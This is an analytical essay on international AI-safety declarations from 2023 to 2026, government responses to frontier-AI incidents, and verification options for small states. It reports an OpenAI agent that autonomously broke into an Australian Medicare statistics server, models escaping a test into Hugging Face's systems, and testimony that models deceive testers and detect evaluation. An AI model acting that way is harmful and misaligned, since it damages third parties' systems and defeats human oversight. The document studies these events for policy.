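Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments without frontier labs signed at least six international texts on AI, most of them at summits. They have largely kept their promises to study catastrophic risk. In 2024 they also said they would propose limits on it before the next summit, in February 2025, but they did not do so in time. The two texts from autumn 2026 ask more of companies than the earlier ones did, but no court or regulator can enforce either.

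A signature alone is weak evidence that a government is concerned about catastrophic risk, because a government that ignores the risk can sign too. It is stronger evidence if the government had to give something up to sign, if outsiders could tell when it broke its promise, or if funding or legislation followed. The table gives the most precise promise about catastrophic risk in each text, including one text that only companies signed.

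| Text | Who signed | Most precise promise | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks together | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Propose risk thresholds before the next summit | No |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework before the next summit | By ten of the 16 |
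| Paris statement, February 2025 | 64 countries and organisations | None | |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None | |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, later 26 | Share reports of serious incidents | Too early to tell |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six to nine countries, nine or ten companies | Developers can shut down their own models | Too early to tell |

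### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) notes that the United States and China both signed it. The signatories agreed that they needed to cooperate to understand and manage the risks, but the declaration didn't require any government to take a specific action, so none could be shown to have broken it.

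The work around the declaration achieved more than the declaration itself. Governments backed a shared scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report and is now in its second edition. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up testing institutes within about a year of the summit. Institutes cost money, so they are the best evidence that a summit changed what governments did. But Britain had assembled the team behind its institute before the summit, and some of the others might have followed its example without one.

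In Seoul, six months later, ministers were more specific. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 countries and the EU signed their statement. China did not sign. According to The Next Web (2024), the signatories agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological and chemical weapons. A threshold is a level of danger at which a developer has to stop or add safeguards. As an invented example, a rule might ban the release of any model that raises an untrained person's chance of making a nerve agent from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

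The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had "set the ambition" of developing proposals with companies, researchers and civil society in time for the next summit, in France. The ministers' statement listed factors that assessors might consider, including a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the ways people could misuse it, but set no thresholds for them.

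The Paris summit opened in February 2025 without the thresholds, and governments still have not agreed on any. One obstacle was that a limit needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it, which the institutes had found hard to achieve in their first joint test. But governments could have published provisional limits and revised them later, as several companies did. No government appears to have taken on drafting them.

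Each company has therefore set its own thresholds, and the least cautious one determines how safe everyone is.

The companies' promises in Seoul were easier to check. Sixteen developers from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and South Korea promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, unless they had already done so. They also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

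METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments after the Seoul summit, so ten of the original sixteen companies had kept their promise, although xAI's framework was still a draft. Mistral, the developer France could most easily have pressed, was among the six that had not. It later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for a similar document and is backed by legal duties.

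It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring them. No government or independent body had the job of deciding who was right.

### Paris and New Delhi

The 2025 summit in Paris produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including China, the Vatican and the African Union Commission. Tech Monitor describes the statement's main themes as openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics, along with narrowing digital divides and AI's energy use, which governments had not formally discussed at such a meeting before. The statement includes safety and security as general aims.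 Outsiders would not be able to tell if a signatory broke it, and signing it required no sacrifice.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Britain said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. That was partly a complaint that the statement was too weak, so a missing signature does not necessarily show indifference. Britain already had the largest AI testing institute of any government.

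The money that followed the Paris summit went mostly into building AI. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French data centres and other AI projects, most of it private. A government that hopes to attract such investors has a reason not to discuss, in the same week, when their models would be too dangerous to release.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on access to AI, skills and economic growth. The declaration was entirely voluntary and set no limits on any model, which probably helps explain why the United States signed it after rejecting the Paris statement. Wider access was itself a priority for India and many poorer countries, so the lack of limits doesn't show that they had considered catastrophic risk and dismissed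 it.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Attitudes changed after AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. In mid-September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Neither country had signed at the Bletchley or Seoul summits.

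Early reports gave different counts of the countries that had joined. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names, including two from Finland (Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo) and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The names therefore represent 20 countries, the figure in the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or Stanciuc's count included Finland twice.

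France joined the Call on 23 September, and two days later the Norwegian government's list had 26 countries. Perspektif reports that von der Leyen's signature does not commit every EU member, and that Italy and Poland were still missing, as were Britain, China and the United States. The Call remained open to others. Its first supporters included Germany, Canada and Australia, but also Kenya, Moldova, Kazakhstan and Iceland, so support extended beyond rich countries.

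The Call makes three requests:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold

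The first request is the most demanding, but it is addressed to companies, which can test their own models but cannot make testing mandatory for their rivals. Only a law can do that, and none of the signatories promised to pass one. Støre's comparison with arms companies is useful because governments control those companies through licensing rather than appeals.

Signing required little new from the EU countries on the original list, because EU law already requires developers to test the most capable models and report serious incidents. Those eight countries were mostly asking others to adopt similar rules. They were also asking for outside testing, which EU law does not require, so a developer in the EU can still test its own models. They could show that they are serious about this by pressing the Commission to require it.

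The second request is a fair test of Canada's domestic policy, because Canada could start by requiring its hospitals and banks to report serious incidents. Kenya could do more by passing its AI bill.

The United Arab Emirates probably took the largest risk in signing. It depends on American chips, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had rejected global governance of AI outright at the New Delhi summit. But the text the Emirates signed only asks states to "explore" a global institution, which gave Washington little reason to retaliate. Vague wording makes signing less risky, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of a state's commitment.

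### The Security Council

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI as a theme throughout the week. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* names the invited executives as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that they spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

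Bengio told the Council that the companies themselves admit the risks could be catastrophic, and he asked governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before going ahead, whereas the Call's first request would require it only to test its model. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warning that frontier models have deceived people in tests and can recognise when someone is testing them.

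The Council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China, the two countries with frontier labs, can each veto them. It can therefore give states without frontier labs a hearing, but it cannot impose a rule that either country opposes. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. A new institution with powers of verification would need a treaty, and it could inspect only the countries that accepted that treaty. The Call's third request has the same problem, because nearly everything to be verified is in two countries that did not sign the Call.

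### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All six had already backed the September Call. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Stanciuc lists ten companies that signed, and the Dutch government lists nine, leaving out Sakana AI of Tokyo. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

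In the most useful promise, developers agree to have a way of shutting down any model they control, including during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. An evaluator with access could check whether a lab can reliably halt a training run. But the promise cannot cover copies that a company no longer controls, such as downloads of Mistral's open-weight models.

Other promises are easier to avoid. Under one, developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could change nothing and still claim to be complying. The signatories also see value in better arrangements for sharing information about dangerous incidents, and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

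Governments themselves promised to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is cheap, needs nobody else's consent and is easy to verify. The signatories as a group will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They set no date for any of this. Governments also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders. That could matter a great deal to a state without a frontier lab, since its citizens might need to seek compensation from a company in California, but the law would still have to be drafted.

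The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The text supports this, since it includes no penalties or deadlines and names nobody to judge whether signatories have complied. Stanciuc notes that it also lacks shared risk limits. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how the commitments would be enforced or how well they could work without the United States and China.

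The lack of agreed thresholds is a greater weakness than the lack of penalties. The Seoul ministers promised to propose thresholds by early 2025, and four of the six governments that first signed in Paris, counting Finland through the EU, had a part in that promise. Agreed thresholds would at least let journalists and rival companies see when a lab had crossed one, whether or not a penalty followed. Even a strict regulator would have nothing definite to enforce without them.

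### What has followed so far

No government appears to have announced a law or a budget to carry out either autumn text. Only eleven weeks have passed since one and less than four since the other, and a law usually takes a year or more. The follow-up so far has been more diplomacy. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance, along with computing power and defence, in the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway will also make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

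Signatures have been a poor guide to spending and lawmaking. Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and did not join the September Call, yet it spends far more on testing than the countries that signed both. South Korea, which has written its own binding duties for model developers, was not among the Call's original supporters either. Canada has signed nearly everything but still has no law on general-purpose models.

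Summits may do more for governments already inclined to act. A minister who wants a testing institute can use an approaching summit to get money from the treasury, because the prime minister will need something to announce. That would explain why several institutes appeared in the year after Bletchley. It would also explain why the ministers' threshold promise produced no result, since no single government could announce it as its own achievement.

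### Why the theme changed, and changed back

The organisers named the first summit for safety, the third for action and the fourth for impact. The Trump administration did not start this change. The British announcement from Seoul in May 2024 already used the name "AI Action Summit", eight months before Trump returned to office and while Washington still supported the safety agenda. France, which hosted the Action Summit, wanted investment and had Mistral to promote.

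American pressure made the change harder to resist. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By the end of 2025, the international network of institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name. None of this proves that Washington asked for the changes, but governments that wanted American cooperation had an obvious reason to make them.

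The signatures suggest that many governments sign whatever the host has drafted. At least twelve of the Call's twenty original countries appear on the list of signatories of the 2025 Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Norway, for example, joined a coalition on AI's energy use at the Paris summit, and its digital minister said she wanted to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*. In March 2026 it agreed with Canada to explore work on frontier models with safety built in, but the agreement also promised less bureaucracy for companies adopting AI, according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). Six months later Norway was leading the campaign for control.

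Governments also showed some neglect. A government that cared about the Seoul thresholds would have asked in Paris what had happened to them, and few if any did so publicly. Britain came closest when it complained about what the Paris statement left out.

Free-riding does not explain the pattern well. If these governments had been relying on the United States to handle the risk, they should have done more in 2025, when it lost interest and did less. Most of them turned to other subjects instead, as one would expect of governments that follow the leading power or the host. The September Call is harder to explain as deference, because its supporters signed without the United States and asked for an institution that an American official had rejected seven months earlier. Norway's turn as chair in 2027 will help to show whether their concern was more than a reaction to that summer's headlines.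 That explanation will be much less convincing if frontier safety is still Norway's first priority after a quiet year, and has a budget.

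## What has made governments take the risk more seriously?

In July 2026 the Australian government was planning AI rules that dealt mainly with data centres and copyright. In September it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health portals, and by November it had promised a regulator for frontier labs. This is the clearest case of an event leading a government without a frontier lab towards regulating the labs. Elsewhere, the alarms of 2026 mostly led governments to improve their cyber defences or to look for AI that the US government could not cut off.

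The inequality's terms for belief, efficacy, benefit at home, cost and dependence may all have shifted in 2026, often within weeks of each other, so the order of events alone does not show which shift mattered.

### Mythos and the belief in better hackers

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company did not release the model to the public. It gave access to twelve partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than forty other organisations, so that they could fix their own systems.

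Governments reacted quickly. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), published advice two days after the announcement and a fuller version three weeks later. British ministers wrote to business leaders the same month. Governments had reason to be sceptical, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a powerful product would help sell them. But Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in simulated attacks and published its findings, so other governments had evidence from a body with no commercial interest in the product.

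These governments came to believe that AI would help hackers. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". The agencies recommended stronger basic security. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that Australia's advice to its own departments treats frontier AI as worsening existing weaknesses, not as a new kind of risk. A minister could accept all of this and still give no weight to the risk of losing control of AI.

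Earlier cyber crises had a similar effect. In 2017 a self-spreading program hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House credits such crises with making the world's networks more resilient.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

The Australian breach was different because nobody had told the agent to attack anything. OpenAI had asked an internal model, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

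Early on 19 June, Canberra time, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got the server to run its commands, then read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. Prime Minister Albanese also said that it had exposed no personal information (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*).

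OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Albanese told the public on 23 September. By then the breach had been secret for 97 days, and for the first 84 the Australian government had no way of knowing about it.

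### Did the breach cause the new rules?

A day after the disclosure, the prime minister's department opened a review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cites the breach as the reason and states that the findings will inform Australia's planned AI standards. Within a week the government also ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced the regulator.

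The table compares that announcement with the plan Albanese (2026) presented on 15 July in *AI in Australia's interests*. At that time, neither he nor OpenAI's security team seems to have known about the breach.

| | Plan in July | Plan in November |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Data centres' land, power and water, and artists' control of their work | Safety and security of frontier models |
| Testing of models | Not mentioned | Independent evaluation, which Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out |
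| Incidents | Not mentioned | Developers must notify the government rapidly |
| Enforcement | One national framework | A regulator with "significant penalties" |
| Law | Bill early in 2027 | Bill in 2027 |

There is strong evidence that the breach prompted the new duties. They address what went wrong, since OpenAI failed to contain the model and reported the breach late. Ministers also gave the breach as their reason. Tony Burke, the cyber security minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The same article describes a possible new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

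But some kind of law was already coming. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), on the website of an independent member of parliament, notes that by 10 July the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, was considering new powers over frontier risks. Australia also backed the September Call for Control about two days after the prime minister's office learned of the breach and two days before the public disclosure. The breach probably made frontier safety a priority in a bill that was already scheduled. Without that bill, the response might have been slower or weaker.

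A change in belief does not fully explain the response. On 21 July OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, which was at least as good evidence of what such models could do as the later incident in Australia. That week Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised Albanese's speech for ignoring AI security, a little unfairly, since he had spoken six days before the admission. But the planned standards that Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described in August still included copyright protections and rules on data centres' energy and water. The government changed course when the victim was Australian, because voters then had a reason to care and ministers had to explain what they would do.

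Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but treated it as a sign of a larger risk, warning that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". The planned rules address that larger risk. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that developers would have to manage serious risks and keep security controls at every stage of development, and report "misaligned behavior". The rules could therefore cover a model still in testing, which the EU's law may not.

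Other governments cited incidents too. Norway's prime minister launched his campaign after that summer's intrusions, and the EU's AI Office sent its October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after the same events. But Norway's campaign produced a joint statement, and the EU already had its law. Australia was the only country where an incident led to a plan for new binding duties.

### A precedent for being copied

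A government can become more confident that its actions matter after a similar effort has worked. Albanese's example was Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. He said in July that critics had called the ban too late and too hard, and that more than twenty countries had since adopted or begun to adopt age limits. He concluded that Australia can "set a standard that changes the way the world looks at an issue".

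Whether a law's benefits to a country exceed its costs can depend heavily on whether other countries copy it. Suppose an Australian law on its own would lower the probability of human extinction by one in 50 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, that reduction would be worth $5.6 million to Australia's 28 million people, which would barely fund a regulator. If twenty countries copied the law because of Australia's example, and each copy reduced the risk by the same amount, the total benefit to Australians would be about $118 million.

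This is good evidence that the precedent gave Albanese confidence, but in July he was applying it to copyright and data centres. It is less clear that it carries over to frontier models. A social media company can block Australian children without changing its service for anyone else. A lab could likewise withhold a model from Australia and keep training it in California. It therefore matters more for frontier models that other countries copy Australia's rules, because a lab can give up one medium-sized market more easily than twenty. Albanese also pointed out that AI companies need land and energy, which gives Australia something to bargain with, though only while they want to build there.

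### The June order and the question of access

At the start of June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. Around the same time, Anthropic extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models now came under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that this included foreigners inside the country. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers.

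The stated concern was safety. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said officials feared that the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with finding software flaws could be bypassed. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check whether the danger justified it. The US government also appeared to press OpenAI to limit access to its newest model, and later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

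Most foreign governments seem to have concluded that they needed a more reliable supply of AI. They could instead have concluded that Washington now considered some commercial models dangerous enough for emergency controls. Winter-Levy and colleagues list the strategies that governments and analysts have proposed: building national models, pooling resources to build one jointly, finding a chokepoint in the supply chain, adopting AI faster, or betting on new technical directions. All of these concern access or economic position, and none would make a frontier model safer.

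Worry about access also predated the order. On 3 June Chatham House warned that most governments and central banks might come to depend on American companies for their cyber security, and that aligning with one superpower would not guarantee access in a crisis. Washington's order nine days later supported the second warning. In July Albanese said that a country "always dependent on someone else, somewhere else" would always be vulnerable, and that he wanted more AI made in Australia. He did not mention the order, so it is only a possible cause of his remarks.

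In theory, the order could make a dependent government either bolder or more timid. Suppose access to American models is worth $500 million to a country that is considering strict rules for the labs. If it expects a 20 percent chance of losing access when it regulates and no chance when it keeps quiet, regulating has an expected cost of $100 million. After June, it might think that even a quiet country has a 10 percent chance of losing access. Regulating would then add only 10 percentage points of risk, and its expected cost would fall to $50 million. But if the order also convinces the country that Washington is more willing to punish it for regulating, and the chance of losing access after regulating rises to 40 percent, the expected cost is $150 million.

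Fear of Washington did not stop Australia from announcing rules for American labs five months after the order. Australia may have been unusually safe because it was a close ally with an obvious grievance. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Hall interviewed, expected the dispute to be manageable because "Australia wants OpenAI to be there".

If allies were free-riding, we would expect them to do less once Washington began testing and restricting models. Several did more over the following months, which fits better with governments following a leading power. But the summer's intrusions happened between Washington's actions and theirs, and could also explain why they did more.

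### What governments will pay for

Governments find it easiest to pay for protection that their own citizens will notice. On 11 June, Australia announced the next stage of its cyber security strategy, with a further A$89.3 million over four years, according to Cyber Daily. *Securing our future* (2026), from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, cites "rapid jumps in capability" from technologies such as AI. The strategy dates from 2023 and covers threats of every kind, so Mythos may have changed how the government justified the spending more than how much it spent.

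Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.4 million over the same number of years, about a third as much. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, asks whether that is enough and compares it with Singapore's institute, which gets around A$11 million a year. Singapore spends about A$1.80 per person each year and Australia about 26 cents. If larger countries contributed more, as in the story of Big and Little Atlantis, Singapore would spend less than Australia.

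The economic cost of regulating may also have fallen. In July Albanese warned that trying to legislate for every risk could drive investment away. However, frontier labs that sell in Europe already have to test their models and report serious incidents there, so similar Australian duties would add fairly little to their costs. Albanese called Australia "the first mover", but the EU's earlier rules probably reduced the investment Australia risked losing by acting.

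### Outside money

Charities can fund work that a finance ministry would not. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make advanced AI safe. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call's advisers include Yoshua Bengio and Anton Leicht.

The call is for researchers, writers, builders and conveners to work on getting governments to recognise the stakes, building leverage and using it for safety, and helping the United States and China to coordinate. In terms of the inequality, the call could raise belief and lower costs, because a ministry without AI specialists would get free analysis. It could also give that ministry an excuse to leave the work to charities.

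Applications closed on 23 October and the foundation allows up to eight weeks for final decisions, so it is too early for its funding to have affected policy. So far governments have influenced the foundation, which justifies its interest by citing the EU's AI Act, Britain's institute and a research agenda that Singapore convened, all of which came before the funding.

### What voters want

Public opinion has more clearly pushed governments to regulate AI in general than to prevent catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions public distrust alongside disputes over data centres, energy and copyright. Voters who distrust AI because of their electricity bills are not asking for tests of what AI models know about biological weapons. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* treats trust mainly as a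 condition for getting people to use AI. Around July, six ministers published the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which covered harm to consumers, including young people.

The social media ban had stronger public pressure behind it, and Albanese credited grieving parents who had campaigned for it. There are no bereaved parents to campaign about a catastrophe that has not happened, so campaigners have to rely on forecasts or on smaller incidents such as the Medicare breach. Chatham House listed public outcry among the reasons the weeks after Mythos were a rare opportunity for middle powers to agree on crisis plans. But outcry fades, and a crisis plan does less than a rule that might prevent the crisis.

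### Governments that saw the same events and did little

Australia did little about frontier models until the breach. In 2025 its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended a pause on mandatory guardrails for AI. The governing Labor party was divided over whether to take a "lighter touch" or pass a comprehensive law, according to *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Mythos, the June order and the Hugging Face intrusion did not visibly settle the argument.

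The government could still scale back the November plan. It has not set the penalties or published the full review, and accepting the recommendations partly means agreeing to "consider" changes, as with criminal penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Testing every frontier model would also be a large job for an institute with about A$7 million a year. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers were in the plan.

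Most other governments have done even less. Winter-Levy and colleagues found in October that many middle powers had not yet made any serious moves, even on access. Australia appears to be the only supporter of the September Call that has since announced a new law for frontier labs, and its ministers presented that law as a response to the breach.

Canada is the most useful comparison with Australia. Its cyber agency joined the same Five Eyes warning, its people lost access to the same models in June, and its government signed both autumn statements, but it still has no law on general-purpose models. The most obvious difference is that no lab has told Canada that the lab's AI agent broke into a Canadian government server. Canada differs in other ways, including its wish to commercialise its own AI industry, and two countries cannot settle the question.

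## What can one small state contribute?

A small state can protect its own people against AI-aided attacks without anyone's permission. It can also prepare technical methods and legal arguments that larger countries may need later, though it cannot stop a lab's training run. The best precedent is Sweden, which helped work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests almost twenty years before governments negotiated one.

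A government choosing between contributions needs to know what each costs, how it would lower the risk, whether it would help at home if no other country acted, and whether it requires a large power's consent. The table gives rough answers for a country of five million people. The costs are estimates, not published budgets.

| Contribution | Cost a year | How it lowers the risk | Helps if nobody else acts? | Needs a large power's consent? |
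|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | $5–15 million | Rivals can check each other's promises | Slightly | Not to develop it, but to use it |
| Legal and diplomatic campaigns | $1–3 million | Sets goals and duties that others can cite | No | No |
| Safety research | $5 million or more | May produce a method every lab can use | Slightly | No, but labs must adopt it |
| Tests in neglected languages | Under $1 million | Finds gaps in safeguards | Partly | Only for unreleased models |
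| Protection at home | $10–25 million | Limits the harm from misuse | Yes | Mostly not |
| Hosting talks | $1–2 million | Rivals can talk in a crisis | No | Yes, from both sides |

### How Sweden prepared for a treaty that did not exist

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. That year's treaty left underground tests legal.

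Better seismology would have reduced the need for inspectors. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a network of up to 170 monitoring stations that was proposed in 1958 but never built. The network would have identified 90 percent of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100.

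Sweden had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither Cold War alliance. In 1966 it invited scientists from Japan, India, Australia and Canada to compare methods of detecting nuclear tests (NZPA-Reuter, *Swedish Disarmament Bid*). SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, then published *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), written by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The report found that explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere and that those under 1 kiloton were hard to detect. It suggested a network of 50 to 100 good stations.

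In 1973 two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its job was to specify how a monitoring system would work, not to negotiate. Throughout its twenty years, Swedes chaired it and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament recorded Sweden's announcement in early 1977 that it would submit a draft treaty, but the conference did not negotiate one until 1994.

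By 1978 the group had designed a network of more than 50 stations, with a system for exchanging data and international centres to analyse it. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, describes how members then tested the design. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent measurements to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. A second test in 1991 added a centre in Canberra, and a third began in 1995 with 60 countries. The group practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so nobody had to set off a bomb to show that the system worked.

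The UN adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, attribute the timing to a window of political opportunity, so the scientists did not bring the treaty about alone. But negotiators could adopt a system that already worked, and they finished in about two years. Dahlman, Console and Ringdal all belonged to the group, so they have reason to think well of it, but the treaty's monitoring network does follow the group's 1978 design.

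The treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and some have not. Its monitoring network runs anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Norway's experience shows the advantages and dangers of relying on a large power. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for an array of seismic instruments in south-eastern Norway to record Soviet nuclear tests. In 1976 it changed its priorities and cut the funding. Norwegian and American scientists then designed a smaller array, which other countries copied. After the Cold War, seismologists compared the recordings from NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that ran the array, with American and Soviet records of their own tests. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, NORSAR had recorded all of the tests.

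Dahlman thinks the group succeeded because it had a long mandate, a formal link to the diplomats and only two chairmen in twenty years. A small state can supply these more easily than a large one, whose priorities change with each administration.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI training, each would suspect the other of cheating. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives examples of promises that inspectors might need to check, such as a company's promise that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones, or that a model in use is the same one that passed its safety tests.

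The most detailed design is by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It would work as follows:

1. Inspectors attach recording devices to the cables that connect the machines in a data centre.
2. The devices send the inspectors a short code for each piece of traffic. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can work out the data from the code.
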